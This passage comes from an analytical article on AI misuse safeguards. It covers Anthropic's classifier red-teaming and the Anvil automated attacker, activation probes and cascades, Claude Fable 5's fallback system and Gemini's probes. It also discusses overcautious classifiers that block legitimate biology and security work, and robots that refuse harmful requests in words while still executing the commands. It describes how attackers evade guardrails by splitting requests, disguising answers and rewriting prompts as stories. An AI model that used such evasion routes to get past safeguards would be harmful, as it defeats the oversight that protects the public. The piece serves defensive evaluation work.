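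They used this data to train two classifiers. The input classifier judged the request. The output classifier received only the answer and estimated, after each token, whether the full answer would be harmful. If the score passed a threshold, the system cut the answer off. One high score was enough to end an answer, so the developers gradually shifted the training from the score at each token, s, to the highest score so far:

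training score at token t = (1 − ω) × s_t + ω × max(s_1, ..., s_t).

The weight ω rose from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. Using the highest score from the start could have made training unstable, because only one token in each answer would have affected the model's weights.

### Two early tests

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a prompting strategy that works on most questions in a field. They were less worried about isolated answers, because someone without expertise would need reliable, detailed help with a long series of steps. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each of ten steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This figure is an illustration rather than a risk estimate, because it assumes that the steps are independent and that the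 attacker can't fill the gaps from a textbook.

About 183 people took an active part, for an estimated 4,720 hours (the lower bound of the 90% confidence interval is 3,242), and submitted 113 reports. No participant got all ten target questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model gave, although nine got more than six answered. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable in a product.

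The best-known result, a cut in jailbreak success from 86% to under 5%, comes from a different test of a later, much more lenient version of the system. Sharma and colleagues ran jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons, including techniques they had kept out of the training data, with and without the classifiers. The test was automated and used prepared attacks, so nobody revised a prompt after it failed. The first system's usable version therefore faced a much easier test than the version that was too strict to use.

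Four of the 339 active participants in a later public challenge completed all eight levels. Anthropic reports one universal jailbreak from its bounty programme for the first system.

### Harm that shows only in the whole exchange

Further testing exposed two weaknesses in checking inputs and outputs separately. An attacker could scatter a harmful request among harmless material so that the input classifier saw nothing obvious to flag. They could also have the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless unless read with the request. The photo of a rubbish tip and its caption can get past separate image and text filters in the same way.

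These disguises also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions using two of them, and its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. A disguised answer may therefore be too poor to help an attacker much. But the gap between the two figures suggests that attackers could find other disguises that reduce accuracy less.

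An exchange classifier closes much of this gap by judging the request and the answer together. It first scores the request alone. Then, as the model generates its answer, the classifier scores the conversation and the answer so far after each batch of tokens, and the system can stop the answer after any batch. The classifier keeps its earlier computations, so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation each time.

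Cunningham and colleagues found that a classifier needed no special training to read the whole exchange. They took the kind of classifier they already used on requests and gave it the answer as well. It replaced both older classifiers, but needed about 50% more compute than the two combined.

### How the red-teaming worked

In a January 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. They gave testers a guarded model and eight target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The testers had to find a single strategy that produced detailed answers to all eight, and the largest reward ranged from $25,000 to $35,000.

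Language models graded the answers. For each question, they compiled a checklist of key information that an unguarded model's answers usually contain, then counted how many items a tester's answer covered. An answer succeeded if it scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's. A "high-risk vulnerability" was an attack that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions.

A rubric can overstate or understate the danger of an answer. In the 2025 programme, some of the best-scoring reports contained very long answers that gained points through length, and others had reworded the question until it was almost harmless. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers would have helped an attacker much less than their scores suggest. But an answer with half the detail may be enough for someone with scientific training.

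| System | Model it guarded | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Two-stage cascade of exchange classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Production system, a cascade with a probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

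Four of the 13 attacks on the oldest system drew answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail, as did one of the two attacks on the exchange classifier. The testers found no such attack on the production system in an estimated 1,736 hours.

### Whether the newer systems are really stronger

The rates fall steadily, but they rest on very few findings. At the oldest system's rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four vulnerabilities, and the testers found two in the exchange classifier. An exact test shows how easily chance could cause this. If the two systems were equally hard to break, each of the 15 vulnerabilities would have had a 24.5% chance of being in the exchange classifier, because it received 24.5% of the queries. The probability that it would have two or fewer is

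P(X ≤ 2) = Σ C(15, k) × 0.245ᵏ × 0.755¹⁵⁻ᵏ, for k = 0, 1 and 2,

which is about 0.25. A difference this large in the newer system's favour would therefore occur about one time in four with no real improvement. The same calculation gives about 0.11 for the two-stage system and 0.15 for the production system.

Combining the three newer systems gives 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and the probability drops to about 0.045. This is some evidence that classifiers that read the whole exchange are harder to break, but it's weaker than it looks because nobody planned that grouping before the results were known.

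These calculations also treat every query as an independent attempt, which understates the uncertainty. The production system's testers sent about 114 queries an hour, so many were probably small variations on the one before. A single skilled tester could also account for several of the findings.

For the last two systems, Cunningham and colleagues also replaced four of the eight questions, which could matter a great deal because difficulty varied widely. In the 2025 programme, testers got an answer to the hardest question in only four reports and to the easiest in more than 30. The later testers also received the old questions and rubrics for practice, and the top reward rose to $35,000. The practice material and larger reward should have made the newer systems easier to break, which strengthens the case for a real improvement. But the programme also cut the rewards for attacks that answered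 fewer questions, so testers had less reason to submit one that worked on only six.

The guarded models also differed. Cunningham and colleagues think this hardly affects the comparison, since the classifiers provide most of the protection. The 2025 paper supports this view. On a sample of prompts from the first bounty programme, safety training lowered the attack success rate only from about 16% to 14%, while adding both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%. The comparison between the two oldest systems is probably the fairest, because the questions did not change until after those tests, but it depends on just two findings in the exchange classifier.

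Discovery times are also inconclusive. Finding the production system's only high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that this is the longest time to a first discovery for any of the four systems. However, the first of 13 discoveries in one system will usually come sooner than the only discovery in another, even if the two systems are equally strong. The times were also self-reported by the testers.

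### What "no universal jailbreak" means

Anthropic's main claim for the production system is that no tester found a universal jailbreak. In 695,000 queries to the oldest system, testers found four attacks that got it to answer all eight questions. At that rate, 198,000 queries would produce about 1.1 such attacks on average, and none about a third of the time. The production system's result is encouraging, but a system no better than the oldest one could easily have achieved it.

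The claim also depends on the definition of a universal jailbreak. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues define one as a jailbreak that consistently works on a majority of the questions in a field, but their headline result counts only attacks that got answers to all eight questions. The production system's one high-risk vulnerability got answers to at least six of the eight, so it would arguably count as universal under the footnote's definition.

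Results for the two-stage system varied with who attacked it. In 569,000 queries, the paid testers found no attack that made the system answer every question in about as much detail as an unguarded model. Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks, though they needed automated tools and substantial effort. In February 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford reported an automated attack that succeeds against these classifiers.

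### When the attacker is another model

Anthropic has since built an automated attacker, Anvil, from its Claude models. 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology press, describes the results. In a bounty programme for Anthropic's biology classifiers, human testers spent more than seven weeks and 430 hours on eight questions. They found a severe jailbreak for one and weaker jailbreaks for three others.

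Anvil attacked three generations of production classifiers with the same eight questions, making 24 combinations. It found a more severe jailbreak than the human testers did in 23 of them and matched the testers in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours to find jailbreaks that produced significant harmful information. The human results alone would have made the classifiers look much stronger than they were.

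Anthropic ran this comparison itself, and Anvil had advantages that an outside attacker would probably lack, such as being able to use Claude as the attacking model with its safeguards switched off. When Anthropic switched those safeguards on in a related test, they blocked up to 97% of the red-teaming sessions, most of them at the first request. But an attacker could build a similar system on an open model if that model became good enough at red-teaming.

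Human testers are still needed alongside automated testing. Anthropic sorted samples of attempts by human testers and Anvil into 54 strategies. Both used 30 of them, while 18 appeared only in the human attempts and 6 only in Anvil's, so a developer would be unwise to rely on either alone.

### Measuring effort instead of safety

Red-teaming is better at measuring how much work an attack takes than at showing that a system is safe. In tests of Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards, most tasks took Anvil between 100 and 1,000 messages without the safeguards and between 1,000 and 10,000 with them. Anvil still completed the great majority of the tasks. A tenfold increase in messages could discourage casual attackers, and it gives the operator far more chances to notice persistent ones.

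Keeping the attacker the same also makes comparisons between systems more reliable. Anthropic did this with classifiers that stop its models from revealing their hidden reasoning. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anvil needed 2,631 queries to get substantial leaks in half of its sessions against an early version, and 9,003 against the current one. The four campaigns in the January paper had different questions, rewards and testers, so comparing them shows the classifier's effect much less clearly. But if developers use Anvil's attacks to improve a classifier, the classifier may become harder for Anvil to break without becoming much harder for anyone else.

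Red-teaming can also expose flaws outside the classifier. In the 2025 programme, one reported universal jailbreak turned out to be a programming error that let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. The classifier had worked correctly, so a benchmark of the classifier alone would have missed the problem. Cunningham and colleagues therefore recommend testing the complete system.

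Even a test of the complete system covers only the traffic that passes through it. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's biology classifiers were off for contractors' exchanges over 11 months. Red-teaming the classifiers would not have revealed this, so operators have to check separately that every route to the model runs the guardrail.

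Failing to find a flaw is much weaker evidence than finding one. If testers make n independent attempts without success, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Testers sent the production system 198,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning an attack that works on all eight questions. That result is consistent with a success rate as high as one in 66,000 queries. At the testers' pace, that rate would yield one universal jailbreak per 580 hours of work, which a small group could do in a few months.

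Even that limit applies only to attackers who resemble the testers. The outside experts and Anvil both succeeded where paid testers had found little, so the rate for a better attacker could be far higher. Ruling out a whole class of flaws would take a mathematical proof.

### Checks beyond the exchange

An exchange classifier can still miss misuse that an attacker spreads over separate conversations, each harmless on its own. Anthropic has never presented the classifiers as sufficient alone, and its 2025 safeguards report lists them alongside offline monitoring, access controls, a bug bounty, threat intelligence and rapid response to new jailbreaks.

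Since June 2026, Anthropic has also used a method it calls self-assessment, described in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). After each answer, Claude receives a short instruction to rate the conversation. It returns a verdict, the kind of harm, a priority for human review and a one-sentence explanation. Because Claude has already processed the conversation, this extra step needs little computation.

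On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they leave out any harmful conversation that both missed. A 1% false-positive rate would be far too high for refusals, but according to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, self-assessment only marks conversations for later investigation, and other safeguards do the blocking.

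A model may struggle to assess a conversation in which someone has just deceived it. Anthropic acknowledges that self-assessment can miss harmful activity, especially when users deliberately try to evade it. Even so, Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment uncovered large-scale misuse that no other method had identified. This is useful evidence about the live classifiers because it comes from actual users rather than testers working through eight set questions.

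Anthropic opened another system to business customers in November 2026. Abdullahi writes in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that it looks for patterns across several requests and passes suspicious transcripts to the customer's security team. It could catch an operation an attacker has split across many conversations or agents, but the team may not review the transcripts until after the model has answered.

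## Live-traffic measurements of cascades, probes and fallbacks

Red-teaming measures how hard a guardrail is to break, but operators also have to consider its running cost and false alarms. Anthropic's exchange classifier used more compute than the pair of classifiers it replaced, and it ran on every conversation even though very few were harmful. Developers have since found ways to check most traffic with much less compute. The savings depend on the mix of users' requests, so the most useful measurements come from live traffic.

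### The cost of a cascade

If a cascade's first stage costs c₁ per exchange, its second stage costs c₂, and the first passes on a share p of the traffic, the average cost per exchange is

c₁ + p × c₂.

In the two-stage cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first stage used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If running the second stage on every exchange takes 1 unit of compute, the cascade takes 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units, less than half as much. The first stage accounts for 77% of the cascade's compute (0.33/0.43) because it runs on every exchange.

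Passing on fewer exchanges would therefore save little. Halving the share to 5% would lower the total cost only from 0.43 to 0.38, while halving the cost of the first stage would lower it to 0.27. The saving also depends on who uses the product. A cascade is cheaper than the second classifier alone only while p, the share of exchanges passed on, is below 1 − c₁/c₂, which is two thirds here. A general assistant passes on far less than that, but a tool for biology labs might pass on half its traffic, which would raise the total to 0.83.

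The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the earlier exchange classifier, but only part of that reduction came from the cascade. An updated second-stage classifier alone reduced compute threefold, so adding the first stage contributed a further factor of about 1.8.

A cascade can't catch a harmful exchange that its first stage misses, so its recall is never higher than the first stage's. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of their internal red-teaming examples, and accepted the extra false alarms.

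Cunningham and colleagues describe a different division of work in OpenAI's system, where the first stage only detects whether an exchange concerns a dangerous subject such as biology, and the second judges whether it is harmful. An attacker would probably find it harder to hide the subject than the intent, but the first stage also sends harmless exchanges, such as students' biology homework, to the second.

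### How Anthropic's linear probe works

An activation probe lets the first stage run with almost no extra computation. As a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token at every layer. The probe reuses the protected model's activations, whereas a separate classifier has to process the text again with its own weights.

Cunningham and colleagues join the activations from all layers at token t into one long list, a_t. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

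z_t = w · a_t + b.

Training sets the weights w and the constant b. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) then converts the score into a probability of harm. A score of 0 means 50%, a score of −4 about 2%, and a score of 2 about 88%.

This takes very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a model with 27 billion parameters. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

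A single odd token can produce a high score, so during training the probe averages its scores over the last 16 tokens:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + ... + z_{t−15}) / 16.

The average is high only if signs of harm persist. A window of about 16 tokens worked best in the researchers' tests, and much shorter or longer ones did worse. In use, the system instead blends each new score into a running average, so it stores one number rather than 16.

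The harder problem is that each training label covers a whole exchange, while the probe has to score an answer after every token. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless question about storing solvents, but the user goes on to ask for a weapon in only one of them. That conversation is labelled "harmful" and the other "harmless". Training that weighted every token equally would push the probe's score for the shared opening towards 50%, even though the opening is harmless.

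The researchers solved this with a weighted loss. The loss is the penalty that training tries to reduce, and here the penalty at token t counts in proportion to

exp(z̄_t / τ),

where τ controls how strongly the weighting favours high scores. They set τ to 1. If the opening scores −4 and the later request scores 2, the later tokens count e⁶, or about 400, times as much. The probe can therefore treat the opening as harmless without much penalty, even in the conversation labelled harmful.

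In a harmless conversation, the same weighting heavily penalizes a single confident false alarm. This suits a system that checks answers as they stream to the user, because one high score is enough to stop the answer. Leaving out either the averaging or the weighting made the probe worse in offline tests.

Those tests used about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming, cut to at most 20,000 tokens. With every classifier's threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe. The probe nearly matched a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers, so scientists can be refused much more often than a low average refusal rate suggests.

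The probe and the Haiku classifier also made fairly different mistakes, and together they did better than either alone. The production system therefore combines their scores for every exchange that the probe passes on:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The final score combines the first-stage probe's score with the second-stage classifier's. If the probe's score is 3 and the classifier's is −2, the final score is 0.75, which still leans towards harmful. An attacker who disguises a request so that it fools only the classifier may therefore still fail.

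### The month of shadow deployment

Cunningham and colleagues ran this system in shadow mode on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries, so fewer than one in a hundred of the exchanges the probe escalated would have been refused. The probe would have been unusable as a guardrail by itself at that threshold, because it would have blocked about 5.5% of traffic.

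The table compares this system with the three earlier ones. Compute is relative to the oldest.

| System | Compute | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade of exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system, a cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The drop in compute fits the compute formula. If the first stage uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of traffic, the formula gives about 0.055 of the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything. That is about an eighth of the 0.43 for the two-stage cascade, and the measured compute also fell to about an eighth, from 27.8 to 3.5.

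These figures don't show how much the guardrail adds to the model's compute. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers added about 23%. If the oldest system in the table also added about 23%, the production system would add about 0.8%.

Offline tests had suggested an even larger saving. On the red-teaming data, a similar cascade was more robust than the Haiku classifier alone and used a hundredth of the compute. On live traffic, the cascade passed on 5.5% of exchanges, which implies about an eighteenth of the compute. Anthropic may have chosen a more cautious threshold for production, but a team that planned its capacity from the offline result would have underestimated the compute it needed by a factor of about five.

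The evidence that the new system refuses fewer requests is much weaker. Cunningham and colleagues emphasise an often-quoted fall from 0.38% to 0.05%, or about seven eighths, but the 0.38% comes from the 2025 paper on the first classifiers. Their own version of that older design refused 0.073% of production traffic, and the new system cut that by about a third. It also refused about 40% more requests than the two-stage cascade without a probe.

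Even the rates in the table aren't strictly comparable, because the systems guarded different models and handled traffic from different periods. Running two systems in shadow mode on the same traffic would be a fairer test, since any difference in flags would then come from the classifiers.

Judging by the table, a public dataset can be a reasonable guide to live refusal rates. The researchers set the thresholds of the two oldest systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and the systems refused 0.073% and 0.038% of live traffic. That was close enough to choose a starting threshold, but an operator with unusual customers would still need to measure its own traffic.

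Shadow mode also doesn't measure how users react to refusals. Users whose requests go through have no reason to rephrase them, complain or switch to another product. A live guardrail may therefore flag more requests than it did in the shadow test, because users retry harmless requests that it refused.

### Gemini's probes and very long prompts

Google DeepMind researchers building probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks found that ordinary designs failed on very long prompts. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports tests on prompts that combined short requests with large amounts of code. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

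A simple linear probe averages its scores over the whole prompt, so a short harmful request can barely change the average. If 20 tokens of a 10,000-token prompt score 5 each and the rest score −1, the average is −0.99, almost the same as for an entirely harmless prompt. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, can miss the request in the same way.

The researchers' solution, MultiMax, replaces the average with a maximum. A small neural network first transforms each token's activations into a list y_j. The probe has several "heads", each with its own learned weights v_h, and each head keeps only its highest score:

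score = Σ_h max_j (v_h · y_j).

Harmless text elsewhere in the prompt can't lower this score. But a longer prompt makes it more likely that each head will pick up a token with a misleadingly high value, so false alarms increase. The researchers chose a compromise probe for further tests. It averages over windows of 10 tokens, giving more weight to the tokens it has learned to treat as important, and then takes the highest average.

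The table shows some of their offline results.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% |
| Selected probe, highest window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% |
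| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, given a detection prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% |

Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked but raised the training cost 22-fold because the activations no longer fit in the accelerators' memory. The selected probe did almost as well on long prompts after training only on shorter ones.

The probe in the second row uses a moving average like Anthropic's, and it also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Anthropic's probe might not do the same, because DeepMind's version used only one layer of the model and lacked the weighted loss. But Anthropic's offline tests stopped at 20,000 tokens, so they provide no evidence that its probe can handle prompts 45 times as long.

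None of the probes was good at everything. The selected probe missed 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21% of them. The researchers ranked the probes by a combined error that weighted false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks. This weighting makes sense when attacks are rare, but it means a probe can have a combined error of 2.6% and still miss a large share of some kinds of attack.

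The selected probe also flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. That rate would be excellent for the first stage of a cascade but very high for a product that refuses flagged requests.

DeepMind's cascade accepts prompts that score below a lower threshold, flags those that score above an upper one, and sends only the uncertain cases in between to Gemini. Anthropic's system sends even the probe's most confident alarms to the second classifier. DeepMind's design saves more compute, but nothing corrects the probe when it is confident and wrong.

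The cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash as its second stage had a lower combined error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is much better established than the reduction in error.

The researchers report that Google has deployed probes against cyber misuse in public versions of Gemini, and that these findings informed the deployment. However, the error rates and the one-fiftieth figure come from offline test sets, and the tests covered only prompts, not answers. The results show that the design is promising, and Google considered it good enough to use, but they don't measure how often the deployed probes interrupt real users.

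### Fallback instead of refusal

If flagged requests fall back to a less capable model, harmless users still get an answer, though perhaps a worse one, so the operator can tolerate more false alarms. This is safe only if the second model can't provide the dangerous help the first one could, and the second model needs its own safeguards.

Anthropic uses fallback for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, when a request is flagged in the company's apps, an Opus model answers it in the same conversation. The user sees a notice, and the conversation stays on Opus unless the user switches back. Switching back may trigger another fallback because the flagged request is still in the conversation.

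The classifiers also check everything Fable reads, including files, search results and the assistant's memory of earlier conversations. A user can therefore trigger a fallback without typing anything suspicious, for example by attaching a report that contains malware code.

Developers who use the model through the API have to set up fallback themselves. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) warn in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that every request needs its own fallback setting, including requests from retry buttons and from other agents in the same session. If a developer omits the setting from a request, the user gets a refusal instead of an answer from Opus.

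Bricken and colleagues explain that if the classifier stops an answer midway, the system keeps the part already sent and Opus continues from there. The user gets a complete answer, but the fallback can't remove anything harmful that has already appeared.

Fallback also complicates measurement. A developer who logs the model requested, instead of the one that answered, will count Opus answers as Fable's. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, several outside organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable soon after its launch because it refused some of their test prompts or sent them to Opus. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%.

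### Claude Fable 5 from June to September 2026

Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricted to selected partners because it can find and exploit software flaws. At the launch on June 9, Anthropic said it had tuned Fable's classifiers conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). Most requests about biology and chemistry went to Claude Opus 4.8, whether or not they seemed dangerous.

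Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This can't be compared directly with the 0.05% of queries in the shadow deployment, because a session can contain many queries. If every session had 20 requests and each was equally likely to trigger a fallback, a 5% session rate would mean a rate of about 0.26% per request:

1 − (1 − 0.0026)²⁰ ≈ 0.05.

That would still be about five times the shadow rate. The Fable classifiers also covered far more subjects, so a higher rate is expected.

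The average also doesn't show how unevenly users are affected. Someone planning a holiday would almost never trigger a biology classifier, while a biologist might trigger it repeatedly. CSO, a security publication, reported that routine incident response and forensics work by Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer of the SANS Institute, was sent to Opus 4.8. Anthropic lists incident response and log analysis among the benign uses that its classifiers aren't meant to block, so these were probably false positives by its own definition.

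Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the company's classifier blocks so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable than for earlier models. One benefit is that a weak jailbreak may only unlock requests inside the margin, where little harm is possible. But the margin consists almost entirely of legitimate work, much of it from the security staff and scientists who have the most to gain from the model.

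Complaints can reveal false positives only if users know that a safeguard has intervened. Some of Fable's safeguards were initially invisible. In June, Willison (2026) reproduced an apology from Anthropic, which called this the wrong tradeoff and promised visible fallbacks. Anthropic had chosen invisible safeguards because attackers can probe visible ones, so visible ones have to be more robust and take longer to build. It said the invisible version could be narrower and had very few false positives, but the affected users had no way to report them.

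On June 12, Anthropic suspended Fable after the US government imposed export controls, following a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed its cyber safeguards. The model returned on July 1 with a new classifier, which Anthropic said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for this increase, although coding is one of the model's most common uses.

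In August, Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says Anthropic had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked so that people could use it for other subjects while the classifier improved. Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained it. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology now mostly reach Fable. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to an Opus model, which by August was Opus 5.

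Anthropic says the update reduced biology-related fallbacks across its products by about 85% "in our testing", so the figure may not be a count from live use after the change. The update also started from a block on nearly everything, which makes a large reduction less surprising. Even so, the better model would now answer about 85 of every 100 biology requests that used to fall back, a substantial improvement for harmless users.

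We can't tell from the 85% drop in fallbacks whether the new classifier misses more harmful requests. Suppose the old classifier produced 1,000 fallbacks, 10 of them for harmful requests. The new one would produce 150. If it still caught all 10 harmful requests, precision would rise from 1% to 6.7%. If it caught only 5, precision would still rise to 3.3%, but recall would halve. Anthropic says it verified that the classifier generally still triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but doesn't say how often.

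Kelly, of the vendor Waxell, wrote in a September 2026 article that Anthropic presented the updated Fable 5.1 as causing fewer false positives, while OpenAI warned that the safeguards on its Astra model might slow or stop legitimate work. Anthropic still tells Fable users to expect high fallback rates in cybersecurity. It says its false-positive rates are lowest for biology, distillation and the development of frontier language models.

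To disrupt coordinated attacks, Anthropic now charges for requests in those three areas that the classifiers block before any answer begins. These requests were free at launch. A biologist whose harmless question triggers the classifier may therefore pay for both the blocked request and the Opus answer.

Anthropic has since extended the approach to other models. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Opus 5 also runs a probe on every request and sends flagged ones to a second model, and it falls back on cybersecurity requests less often than Fable does. Anthropic matches its safeguards to each model's abilities. According to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5 has no biology fallback, while the more capable Opus 5.5 sends dual-use biology requests to Opus 5.

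Anthropic also lets organisations that do legitimate security or life-science work apply for access with fewer restrictions. This is probably a better solution for professionals than further tuning, because checking who is asking can sometimes distinguish a vaccine researcher from an attacker who asks the same question, which a classifier that reads only the exchange often can't do.

### Why live traffic doesn't reveal missed harm

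An operator can track flags, escalations, fallbacks and computing costs automatically. It can estimate false positives by having people review a sample of the flagged exchanges. Missed harm is much harder to measure because it is in the unflagged traffic, which nobody labels in full.

If one in 100,000 unflagged exchanges were harmful, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 of them, chosen at random, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

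A better place to look for missed harm is among the exchanges that a cascade's first stage passes on but the system doesn't flag. In the shadow deployment, the probe passed 5.5% of traffic to the second stage and the system flagged only 0.05%, so nearly everything the probe passed on went unflagged. Missed harm is probably more common in this group than in the rest of the traffic, and reviewers could concentrate on the exchanges with the highest scores. But this can't uncover attacks that fooled the probe completely, since those never reached the second stage.

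Independent detectors can find some of them. Anthropic's self-assessment method, for example, uncovered misuse that other methods had missed. But these detectors need stored conversations. When Fable launched, Anthropic began to require 30 days' retention of all traffic to its most capable models, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests and partly to identify false positives. However, *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that some outside evaluators withheld their private test prompts from Fable because of the new policy.

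Nearly all the live figures come from the developers, who chose what to publish. Anthropic has released flag rates, compute use and a percentage cut in fallbacks, but not the share of Fable's fallbacks that were false alarms. Business customers can estimate that share for their own traffic, because the API's usage record shows which model answered each request. A hospital or security firm, for example, can count its fallbacks and review a sample to estimate how many interrupted legitimate work.

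## Simulated and physical trials of robot guardrails

A robot's guardrail has to act before a harmful movement, because no later check can undo the injury once the robot has pushed a shelf onto someone. With a chatbot, an operator can still withhold the answer or have another model rewrite it.

The same command can be safe in one place and dangerous in another. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "move forward", which may be perfectly safe in open space but catastrophic near a cliff or a person. A text filter can't tell these cases apart because it receives the same two words in both. The robot's written reply is also an unreliable sign of what it will do, because some models refuse a harmful request in words but still issue the commands that carry it out.

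Refusing is also more complicated for a robot than for a chatbot, which can just do nothing further. A robot that stops may block something, such as a fire exit, and an aircraft can't stop in mid-air.

### How RoboGuard checks a plan

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, built RoboGuard for robots whose plans come from a language model. The model writes each plan as a list of commands, such as goto(desk_1) or inspect(plant_1), and RoboGuard checks the list before the robot carries it out.

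The designer first gives RoboGuard a description of the robot's commands and some general rules. In the main trials, the rules were to respect privacy, not to harm anyone and to avoid hazardous areas. As the robot works, its software maps the regions the robot can drive to and the objects it can reach from each one. A second language model receives the rules, the commands and the map, but never the user's messages, which makes this "trusted" model much harder to jailbreak than the planner.

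The trusted model works through the rules one at a time and translates them into linear temporal logic, a notation for what must always, never or eventually happen. G means "always", F means "eventually" and ! means "not". If a person is standing in region_1, the model might write G(!goto(region_1)), or "never go to region_1". RoboGuard then joins all the constraints into one formula, in which ∧ means "and":

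φ_safe = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ ... ∧ φₙ.

Suppose a user tells the robot to wait in front of a fire exit. In one of the published examples, the trusted model handles a doorway like this:

G(goto(doorway_1) → F(!goto(doorway_1))).

Under this rule, whenever the robot goes to the doorway, it must eventually do something else. An ordinary program converts the rule into a state machine with two states, "allowed" and "must still leave". The machine starts in "allowed". The command goto(doorway_1) moves it to "must still leave", and any other command moves it back. A plan passes if it leaves the machine in "allowed". The plan [goto(doorway_1)] fails, while [goto(doorway_1), goto(hall_1)] passes, so the robot can still drive through the door.

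Ravichandran and colleagues prove that this stage always returns something that satisfies the formula, whatever the planner proposes, but the formula itself may be wrong. Taken literally, the doorway formula accepts a plan in which the robot drives to the exit and then answers the user, because answering is a command other than goto(doorway_1). The robot would still be blocking the exit. The formula also sets no deadline, although the trusted model's explanation was that the robot must leave immediately. A better constraint would require the next movement command to take the robot somewhere else.

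RoboGuard's published algorithm returns the original plan if it passes and the safety formula alone if it fails, so the planner has to try again. But in their survey, Huang and colleagues describe RoboGuard as supposed to respond to a failed plan by finding a safe one that changes the original as little as possible, for example by adding a final move back to the hall.

### RoboGuard's own trials

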